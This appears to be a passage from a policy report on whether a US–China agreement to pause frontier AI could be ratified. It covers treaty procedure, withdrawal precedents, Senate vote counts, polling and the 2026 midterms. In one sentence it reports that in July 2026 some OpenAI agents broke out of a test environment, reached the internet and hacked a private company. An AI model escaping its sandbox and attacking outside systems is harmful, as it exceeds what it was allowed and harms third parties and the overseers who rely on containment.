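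Even if the section applied, an ordinary statute would satisfy it. But when the Senate approved the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. A future Senate could ignore those declarations, but senators who opposed an AI agreement would quote them.

### China, Britain and the European Union

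China also has more than one way to approve an agreement. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify treaties and important agreements, including political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve other agreements, and ministries can make lesser ones in their own names. A binding cap on training would probably go to the Standing Committee, while a ministry might be able to set up an incident channel on its own.

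The foreign ministry and the other ministries involved send a treaty to the State Council before it reaches the Standing Committee, so most of the argument takes place before any vote. China can also leave a treaty unratified. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998, and has ratified neither. The Standing Committee formally decides whether to abandon treaties as well as whether to ratify them. The US Constitution gives the Senate no such role in abandoning treaties, though the Chinese rule may matter little when the Communist Party leadership has already decided.

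In Britain, ministers ratify treaties, but the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 generally requires them to put the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days first. The House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification by voting against it. A treaty doesn't change British law by itself, so a cap that bound Google DeepMind in London would also need legislation.

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, authorises negotiations and concludes agreements, usually by qualified majority. Many agreements also need the European Parliament's consent. If an agreement covers powers that the member states have kept, such as national security, each state normally has to ratify it too. An AI agreement that covered military computing would probably need ratification by each state.

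### The case for avoiding the Senate

Supporters of an AI agreement might reason that they cannot win two-thirds of the Senate and should use something other than a treaty, since other kinds of agreement bind the United States just as firmly under international law. *Treaties' End* (2008), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, made a similar argument for international agreements in general and proposed replacing most treaties with congressional-executive agreements.

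The claim about the Senate is a political forecast. Senators approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, and Finland and Sweden's entry into NATO by 95 to 1 in 2022, so a two-thirds vote is possible when both parties support it. The claim about international law is correct for executive agreements, which The ALI Adviser notes have the same status there as Senate-approved treaties. Non-binding pledges don't have that status, so a president who avoids Congress by making a pledge instead has not made an equivalent commitment.

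A treaty binding private laboratories would almost certainly need a statute as well. Lower courts have held that public money can't be spent under a treaty without further legislation, and have suggested that a treaty can't create crimes on its own either. Even if 67 senators approved a pause, both houses would still have to pass a law to fund the inspectors and punish a company for a forbidden training run. A treaty could therefore be harder to carry out than a congressional-executive agreement, which Congress can approve and implement in a single law.

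A sole executive agreement is a much weaker basis for restraining companies. In 1948 the US government agreed with Canada to restrict the sale of Canadian seed potatoes in the United States, and later sued an American importer under the agreement. A federal appeals court ruled against the government in 1953 because regulating foreign commerce is Congress's job. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president couldn't turn a treaty obligation into binding domestic law by memorandum. An AI company could cite both cases if a president ordered it to stop training based only on an understanding with Beijing.

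Presidents have room to act when existing law already gives them the powers they need. The Obama administration used this argument for several agreements, and some scholars think it is enough that Congress hasn't objected and no law has to change. Mulligan reports that critics want a specific authorisation in the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. On the broader view of presidential power, a president could probably agree to exchange testing methods, warn China about incidents or adjust chip export controls. Stopping a training run would be much harder to justify because no US agency clearly has that power.

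Measures that rest on a president's orders can also disappear quickly. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ floating-point operations, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The reporting rule was domestic, but an international agreement that depended on it for information would have lost that source the same day.

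#### SALT I, the Iran deal and Paris

Congress can approve a major arms limit without a treaty, as it did with the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement. The agreement froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years while the two governments negotiated a permanent one. President Richard Nixon submitted it to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution. He had signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day as the Interim Agreement, but he submitted the treaty only to the Senate, which approved it by 88 votes to 2.

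The Interim Agreement was nearly as popular and would have passed as a treaty too, so it is poor evidence that a joint resolution can secure approval for an agreement that 34 senators oppose. The vote also gave critics some influence over later talks. Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with fewer strategic forces than the Soviet Union. When the agreement expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep observing its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

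President Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a non-binding political commitment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more inspections, and the United States eased sanctions. Obama needed no new statute because existing laws allowed the president to waive the sanctions. An AI pause would require the government to impose restrictions at home, so this part of the precedent doesn't carry over.

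Congress still passed a law giving itself time to disapprove the Iran deal. But the law meant that opponents, rather than supporters, needed a supermajority: 60 senators to end debate, and two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Only 58 senators voted to end debate, so the deal went ahead with the support of 42. Earlier that year, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from it in May 2018. In June 2026 his administration signed a memorandum with Iran, which the State Department reported to Congress as another non-binding instrument.

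Obama also joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a vote in Congress. The agreement is binding, but American negotiators made sure that countries' emissions targets were not, partly to avoid needing the Senate's consent. On the last day of the talks in December 2015, they objected to a clause under which developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, and the final text has "should". Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, Biden rejoined in 2021, and a second withdrawal by Trump took effect in January 2026.

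The form of both agreements let the next president leave without asking Congress, and for Paris it also weakened the terms before anyone signed. The Paris Agreement continued among its other members after the United States left, but a two-country AI pause would end if either the United States or China withdrew.

### Senate approval does not prevent withdrawal

A president can usually also withdraw from a treaty that the Senate has approved. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and during the nineteenth century Congress and the president generally shared the power to end treaties. Unilateral withdrawal by the president became the norm in the twentieth century.

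Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress challenged this practice after President Jimmy Carter decided in 1978 to end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of their case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because the Senate had not formally opposed the withdrawal. Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision, but only because it followed from the president's power to recognise foreign governments. The Court has never decided whether presidents have a general power to end treaties.

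President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which 88 senators had supported. When 32 members of Congress sued, a federal court dismissed the case on the same political-question reasoning. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and Trump took the United States out of it in 2019, citing Russian violations. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) counts withdrawals from at least 12 major agreements in Trump's first term, five of them Senate-approved treaties.

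These presidents generally used withdrawal clauses written into the treaties. Without such a clause, a lawful exit would be harder, because the Vienna Convention then allows withdrawal only in limited circumstances (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Omitting the clause would also make nervous senators less likely to approve the treaty.

Congress has tried to restrict withdrawal by statute. In 2019 it required 120 days' notice before the United States could leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2020 that the requirement was unconstitutional because only the president could decide to withdraw, and the administration left without complying. Congress went further in 2023. *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*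 prohibits a president from leaving NATO without either the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. Nobody has tested it in court. A similar clause for an AI treaty would at least answer Powell's objection, because Congress would have taken a formal position before any withdrawal.

The form of an agreement matters even less if the president wants to leave it. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2018 that Trump could withdraw from NAFTA, a congressional-executive agreement, because Congress had not restricted withdrawal in the law approving it. He replaced the agreement with a new one instead, so no court ruled on the question.

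Leaving an agreement doesn't repeal the laws that Congress passed to carry it out. If Congress made it a crime to train a model above a certain size and the president then left the treaty, the ban would remain until Congress repealed it, unless the law tied the ban to the treaty. A hostile president could still tell prosecutors not to bring cases and leave inspectors' jobs unfilled. But a company that spent billions of dollars on a banned training run would risk prosecution under the next administration. The implementing law may therefore protect an AI pause more than the Senate's two-thirds vote does.

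But a later Congress can override both. When a statute conflicts with a treaty that has the force of domestic law, US courts apply whichever came later. The United States would still be breaking its promise to China, but American companies could resume training.

### Do treaties last longer?

The best-known attempt to measure the difference is *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, which examined 7,966 agreements that appeared in the State Department's list of treaties in force between 1982 and 2012. About 5 per cent were Article II treaties. Nyarko used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, and counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list.

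Treaties lasted considerably longer than executive agreements. Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 per cent chance of ending during the period he observed if it was a treaty, and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. The gap remained after he accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate. His data didn't separate sole executive agreements from those that Congress had authorised, but treaties still lasted longer when he removed the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, assuming these were the sole ones.

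Nyarko suggests that a president who makes the effort to win 67 Senate votes shows other governments that the promise is serious. If so, treaties should outlast executive agreements by a wider margin when the president has less support in the Senate. He found a slight difference in that direction. At any given time, a treaty's risk of ending was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when support was low, and about 31 per cent when it was high. He calls this evidence preliminary because no president in the period could get two-thirds of the Senate without votes from the other party.

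These results don't mean that turning an executive agreement into a treaty would make it last longer, because presidents may choose treaties for promises that both parties already support and that would have lasted in any form. A contested AI pause approved with just 67 Senate votes could be much less durable than the average treaty.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019) raises a different objection in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, arguing that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant an agreement to last. Many executive agreements end on schedule and are replaced by new ones. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four agreements to supply Taiwan with farm goods, adjusting the products and quantities each time. Under Nyarko's method, the end of each would count as a failure, although the cooperation continued.

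Koremenos also examined 76 agreements involving the United States, drawn from a random sample of 234 in the United Nations Treaty Series. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have an end date. She argues that a time limit can make cooperation possible. In the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept quotas for a few years because they knew they would renegotiate them. By 1983, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Some treaties, however, last indefinitely because they require so little of their members.

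AI fits her description of an uncertain subject unusually well. Better training methods could make a threshold of 10²⁴ operations far too loose within a few years, and progress on safety could make it needlessly strict. A series of short agreements would let governments revise the threshold, but would also give domestic opponents a new chance to stop the pause at every renewal.

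## Opposition in the legislature

Legislators vote against international agreements for different reasons, so a concession that satisfies one opponent may not satisfy another. In the US Senate, most opposition to an AI agreement rests on at least one of four grounds.

| Ground for voting no | What the senator believes | What might change the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the other party | China would cheat and the United States would not | Checks that the senator finds convincing |
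| Fear of losing a lead | The United States would give up more because it is ahead | Terms that also stop China from catching up |
| Defence of sovereignty | Foreigners should not decide what Americans may build | Rules that Congress writes and an American agency enforces |
| Partisan or electoral interest | Supporting the deal would help the other party, or anger voters or donors | A different president, or pressure from the senator's own voters |

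Senators can hold several of these views at once, and the reason they give in public isn't always the one that decides their vote. Distrust of China is a respectable reason for opposition in both parties, so a senator who mainly wants to deny the president a success can cite it too. In that case, better inspections would weaken the senator's argument without changing the vote.

### The opponents' best case

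*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, a Lawfare essay by McBride and Thierer (2025), covers the first three grounds. They expect the American lead in AI to bring large economic and military benefits. They argue that countries cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that illiberal governments would never really be bound. In their view, if the United States accepted limits, its rivals would use the time to catch up or move ahead.

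McBride and Thierer also doubt that inspectors could catch a cheat. Nuclear weapons need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Training an advanced model is expensive too, but they expect that to change quickly. Inspectors would probably need deep access to a model's code and data to check it, and McBride and Thierer think governments and companies have too much at stake to allow that. Companies had already refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access.

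McBride and Thierer's sovereignty argument would apply even if everyone complied. People within a single country disagree about what a "safe" or "fair" model is, so an international standard would have to impose somebody's answer. Limits on what AI systems can do might also limit speech. The First Amendment protects Americans from such limits on speech by their own government, and McBride and Thierer worry that other countries would press the United States to give up some of that protection.

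*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute a week before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, adds two historical warnings. Five powers limited their battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, and the others had planned their navies around limits their rival no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street supports crisis channels and regular talks with China, but advises the United States not to sign anything that limits its companies.

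Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said at a hearing in May 2025 that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style regulation would get in the way. In November 2024 he had asked the attorney general to look into whether European-linked groups, including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, were influencing American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. Cruz objects to foreign involvement itself, so he might not vote for even a well-verified treaty.

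The two historical cases support a narrower conclusion than R Street draws. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so it is good evidence against signing an unverified treaty but weak evidence about a verified one. The naval treaty held Japan to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage while it lasted. Some of the American shortfall was self-imposed, because Congress declined for years to fund all the ships that the naval treaties allowed and did not authorise a fleet up to the limits until 1934. R Street is right that nobody can judge a model's abilities by counting its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but the MIRI draft would use counts of chips and computing power instead. It is open to dispute whether those are good enough substitutes, because better training methods let developers do more with the same chips.

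The argument about the lead depends on what a pause covers. If both countries stopped training larger models, existing American models would stay ahead. China could still spend the time building chip factories and power stations, and come out of the pause in a stronger position. A pause that also restricted chip production would address this objection, but it would cost American companies more.

The Constitution protects speech more than opponents' argument suggests. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override constitutional rights, so American courts could refuse to enforce a term that violated the First Amendment. The United States might then be in breach of the treaty, which opponents could reasonably cite as a reason not to join it. A cap on computing power raises fewer speech problems than the MIRI draft's restrictions on publishing research.

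McBride and Thierer also thought that fears of AI-enabled weapons were overblown. That view has become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that some of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked a private company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). But a senator who accepts that AI is dangerous can still vote against a treaty on the grounds that it would stop careful American laboratories while careless Chinese ones kept running.

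### What supporters have asked for

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to the president. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They pointed out that Washington and Moscow had agreed on verified nuclear limits despite their differences.

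The senators tried to answer the charge of naivety about China. Their letter, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, called for the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They also argued that Congress should keep strengthening American safeguards in the meantime. However, asking a president to consider a pause commits a senator to much less than voting for one, and 30 of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus didn't sign.

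Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they announced on 3 September and unveiled on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. The regulator would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

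A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders's office compares to the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons (Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*).

The bill defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower bar than MIRI's. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president said that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). A court could plausibly find such a model already illegal under the bill. The sponsors would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to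 deceive humans, which could cover more models already on sale. A senator who wanted to ban only a future, uncontrollable system would have good reason to ask for a narrower text.

The bill would also impose the American pause whether or not China agreed to one, so opponents can argue that the United States would lose its lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The Van Hollen letter avoids this objection by asking for a mutual pause. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach.

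### Senators who break with their party

Party membership does not reliably predict who supports talking to China about AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Semafor collected the views of three senators. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's planned dialogue and spoke of setting parameters so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and thought a dialogue would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

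Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote in his *AI Next Steps Letter* (2026) to senior officials that it was "wholly appropriate" for AI to be on the agenda with China. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Democrats in September on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks, including its use to develop biological weapons. Neither position amounts to support for a pause. Banks and Lankford were endorsing talks that their party's president had already arranged.

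Distrust of China unites the parties more than any proposed agreement does. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of a bill by Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, that would require location tracking on advanced chips (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). In May, Senator Chris Coons' office announced a resolution from 16 senators of both parties about the danger China posed to American security and prosperity (*Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat*, 2026).

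This shared distrust could help an AI agreement, because verifying a pause would require knowing where the advanced chips are, and some of the firmest critics of China already want to track them. But it would also make bargaining harder. China wants the United States to loosen its controls on chip exports and might ask for that in return for accepting a pause. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter, and on the same day she appeared with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, to demand tighter limits on chip sales. A president who loosened those controls in exchange for a pause could lose both her vote and Cotton's.

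Democrats also have partisan reasons to oppose a deal that Trump negotiates. Schumer accused him of handing China the technology to win the AI race. After the September summit, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, said that Trump was "giving away the store to China", while the Republican Steve Daines praised the meeting for its constructive tone (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*). They were arguing mostly about trade, but Democrats could easily make the same accusation about an AI agreement.

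### How the test ban treaty lost in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. President Bill Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted two other agreements that Helms hoped to defeat, the Kyoto Protocol and changes to the ABM Treaty.

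In 1999, while the treaty waited in committee, two Republican senators who opposed it, Jon Kyl and Paul Coverdell, quietly canvassed their colleagues. By September they had more than the 34 votes needed to defeat it. Supporters had no comparable campaign and concentrated on getting the treaty out of committee. All 45 Democrats wrote to Helms in July to ask for hearings, and in September Senator Byron Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until the treaty got a vote.

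At the end of September the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered the Democrats a vote within two weeks. They had spent months demanding one and would have looked foolish if they refused, so they accepted on 1 October, although they lacked the votes to win and had almost no time to find more.

Committees then held their hearings within a few days. On 3 October *The Washington Post* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure that Moscow was complying. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories testified that they could not promise that computer simulations and other methods would always be an adequate substitute for testing. Opponents could now argue that Russia could cheat with small explosions while the United States lost confidence in its own weapons. Supporters replied that a test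 too small to detect would have little military value, and that the United States had already stopped testing in 1992, so a treaty would mostly restrain other countries. Undecided senators had about a week to judge these technical arguments.

Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms control treaties, announced that he would vote against the treaty. He doubted that it could be verified or enforced, and he criticised the rushed debate and the administration's failure to prepare the Senate for it.

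By then many senators wanted to avoid the vote. Sixty-two of them, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking Lott to postpone it, and Clinton also asked for a delay in writing. But the Senate had set the date by unanimous consent, so changing it required the same, and a few conservatives refused. On 13 October the treaty lost by 48 votes to 51, with the Democrat Robert Byrd voting "present". Only four Republicans voted for it, so at least 20 of the Republicans who had signed the letter must have voted no.

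Those 20 votes make it hard to say that the treaty was bound to fail, since it could have passed if all 24 Republican signatories had eventually supported it. Many of them probably wanted a delay only to spare the country an embarrassing defeat, and would still have voted no a year later. But a longer process would at least have given Clinton the chance to offer them something. Senators had about seven months and more than a dozen hearings to examine the New START nuclear treaty, which President Barack Obama submitted in 2010, and 13 Republicans voted for it.

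Partisanship also played a part in 1999. The Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial eight months earlier, and few Republicans wanted to give him a major achievement. But the concerns about verification were also sincere, because Lugar and others had voted for treaties that they thought inspectors could enforce. An AI treaty would have a similar weakness if it banned training runs above a threshold and intelligence agencies told senators they couldn't detect runs slightly above it.

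### Voters and the 2026 midterms

In 1999, about four in five Americans supported the nuclear test ban treaty in polls, but the Senate rejected it. Voters have also favoured slowing AI for years. In August 2023, the polling firm YouGov found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*).

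Recent polls show similar results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC survey in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought its pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Around eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

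People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want it to stop. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News in September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Supporters of a mutual pause could tell voters with these views that it would slow both countries and preserve the American lead, and opponents could tell them that China would cheat. The survey doesn't show which argument would persuade more people, and a question about the speed of AI is a weak test of support for a treaty with foreign inspectors.

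Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will hold 56 Senate seats, up from 47, to the Republicans' 44 (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). The 56 include two senators who sit with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). The party's wins included Texas, South Carolina, Kansas, Iowa, Ohio and Alaska, all of which Trump carried in 2024.

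AI was one of several issues in the congressional elections. CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026) reported that voters were frustrated with high prices, the war in Iran and corruption in government. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living and the war. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #85*, found it unclear how much AI had affected the results, even though the organisation favours regulation and had reason to claim a bigger victory. Groups funded by AI companies and investors also spent heavily on both sides, which makes the voters' own influence harder to isolate.

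The election sent some experienced advocates of regulation to Washington. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, will join the House (NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026)). They would vote on any law needed to carry out a treaty. Other Democrats read the result mainly as a mandate against technology companies. In a statement on election day, Casar spoke of protecting jobs and lives from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (2026)).

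Public concern has therefore changed who sits in Congress and made politicians more willing to propose limits on AI. Its effect on votes for a pause agreement is unknown, because the Senate has never voted on one. The nearest evidence is from July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to drop it once it was clearly going to lose. AI companies had wanted it, so the vote suggests that senators will sometimes abandon the industry's position quickly. But many Republicans opposed the moratorium to defend their states' powers, which wouldn't be a reason to support a treaty with China.

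### Do hawks win consent more cheaply?

Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, which made it hard to accuse him of weakness when he went to China in 1972. Political scientists have tested whether hawkish leaders find it easier to make peace. If they do, the president most hostile to limits on AI might be best placed to get them approved.

In survey experiments for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to judge a hypothetical president who either made a conciliatory move towards a foreign rival or kept the existing policy. Some respondents read that the president had a hawkish record and others that he was a dove. Because they assigned these descriptions at random, Mattes and Weeks could attribute differences in approval to the president's reputation.

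Hawks did better than doves when they sought to improve relations. Respondents had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk chose it, presumably because they thought someone inclined to distrust the rival must have had good reasons. They also came to see the hawk as a moderate, but thought a dove who made the same move was following a fixed preference. Hawks kept this advantage whether the policy succeeded or failed.

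These experiments measured the opinions of ordinary citizens rather than legislators. *The Ratification Premium* (2018), by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, deals more directly with legislatures. They argue that a dovish president has to concede more than a hawkish one to get an arms control agreement approved, and they call the difference a ratification premium. A dove needs support from hawkish legislators to reassure the public, and those legislators can demand concessions in return, such as more defence spending.

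The Senate's record on arms control treaties broadly fits the idea that hawkish presidents win ratification more easily. Ronald Reagan, a hawk, got 93 votes for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Jimmy Carter never got a vote on SALT II, his strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and Barack Obama had to promise large sums for nuclear weapons facilities while he sought approval of New START. But there are too few cases to separate the effect of a president's reputation from other differences. Reagan was dealing with Mikhail Gorbachev, while Carter's treaty stalled for good when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

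The finding applies only partly to AI. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" in September 2026, and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. The experiments support the view that if he then asked the Senate to approve a pause, voters would have good reason to think something had alarmed him, and Republican senators who feared losing the race to China would find it harder to call the deal naive.

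They assume, however, that everyone agrees on who the hawks are. Trump is a hawk on AI regulation, but Schumer and other Democrats already accuse him of being soft on China because he has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips there. Senators worried about Chinese cheating might not find his approval very reassuring. His reversal would also seem less informative if he gained something else from the deal, such as Chinese purchases of American goods.

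### Could any pause win 67 votes?

Some opponents and some pessimistic supporters of an AI pause believe that no pause could get through the Senate. That is true only if at least 34 senators would vote against a pause whatever its terms and whichever president submitted it. The Senate that meets in January 2027 will have 44 Republicans, so they can defeat a treaty even if ten of them support it.

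| Votes from the 56 in the Democratic caucus | Republicans needed for a treaty (67) | Republicans needed to end debate on a bill (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 11 | 4 |
| 50 | 17 | 10 |
| 45 | 22 | 15 |

Democrats are probably less united than the top row assumes. Only 17 of them asked Trump even to consider a pause, Blumenthal is wary of talks, and the new senators from conservative states may not want to defend a deal with China to their voters. Losing 11 Democrats would double the number of Republicans needed, to half the Republican caucus.

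Eleven Republicans is still fewer than the 13 who voted for New START under a Democratic president. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because all but two of those 13 had left the Senate by 2026, and their successors work in a more partisan institution. New START also limited weapons the United States already had in large numbers, while a pause would stop private companies from making products they expect to be very profitable.

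The claim's weakest point is its assumption that today's opposition is fixed. Many Republicans now oppose limits on AI, as their president does, but the Senate could vote on a pause treaty only after Trump or a successor had decided to support it, or at least to submit it. If that president were a Republican, partisan loyalty would pull Republican senators towards the treaty, though some Democrats might move away from it. A count of senators in late 2026, while Trump rejects any slowdown, is therefore a poor guide to how they would vote if he changed his mind.

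The vote would also depend on the agreement's terms. The MIRI draft, with its foreign inspectors and a halt that could last decades, would give senators all four reasons to vote no and would almost certainly fail in 2027. A pause of a few months, limited to the largest commercial training runs and with checks that American intelligence agencies endorsed, would be much easier to defend. It might win 67 votes if a Republican president asked for it. Under a Democratic president it would more likely fail, unless at least 11 Republicans became convinced the danger was urgent.

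Supporters who fell short of the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty could still pursue a pause through ordinary legislation. If all 56 members of the Democratic caucus backed the bill, they would need only four Republicans to end debate in the Senate, and they would have a Democratic House. But Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. As long as he opposes a pause, supporters need about as many senators to pass a law as to approve a treaty.

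An accident could change senators' votes faster than any campaign, either for or against a pause. If an American laboratory lost control of a model and people died, more senators would probably support a pause. If the same thing happened in a Chinese military laboratory that had concealed its work, some senators would conclude that China could not be trusted to observe a pause.

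## Opposition inside the executive branch, in Washington and Beijing

The Senate can vote only on agreements that a president sends it, and many of the people who could stop an AI agreement before it reaches the Senate work for the president. Most simply, the president can refuse to negotiate or sign. A department can also hold up an agreement that the president wants, or hasn't decided about, by withholding its clearance, disputing who is in charge or insisting on an exemption for its own programmes. If an agreement takes effect, the department responsible may never write the rules or hire the inspectors.

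A president's veto stands unless the president changes position or is replaced. A firm order with a deadline can end a delay. Weak implementation is harder to fix because it is harder to notice, and the president may believe the matter is settled.

Washington's procedures leave plenty of room for delay. Under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, officials generally need authorisation from the secretary of state or a deputy before they negotiate or sign an international agreement. Departments with a substantial interest in the subject review the proposal first. For an AI pause, those would include at least Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury.

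Opposition inside the executive branch weakened President Jimmy Carter's proposed nuclear test ban. He opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the directors of the weapons laboratories objected that American warheads might become unreliable without testing. During 1978 Carter cut the proposed length of the ban from indefinite to five years and then to three. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty for the Senate to vote on. They also failed because Carter gave priority to SALT II and relations with Moscow collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

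### Trump's position from September to November

In September 2026 Donald Trump came close to vetoing any AI agreement. After Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to slow down, Trump replied that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Arab News reported that in the UN speech where he rejected a "globalist scheme", he also promised to encourage AI rather than rein it in and said the Justice Department would watch it closely. Two days later, with Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted AI kept "exactly where it is" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* has both leaders' remarks). He also refused to put "brakes" on the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

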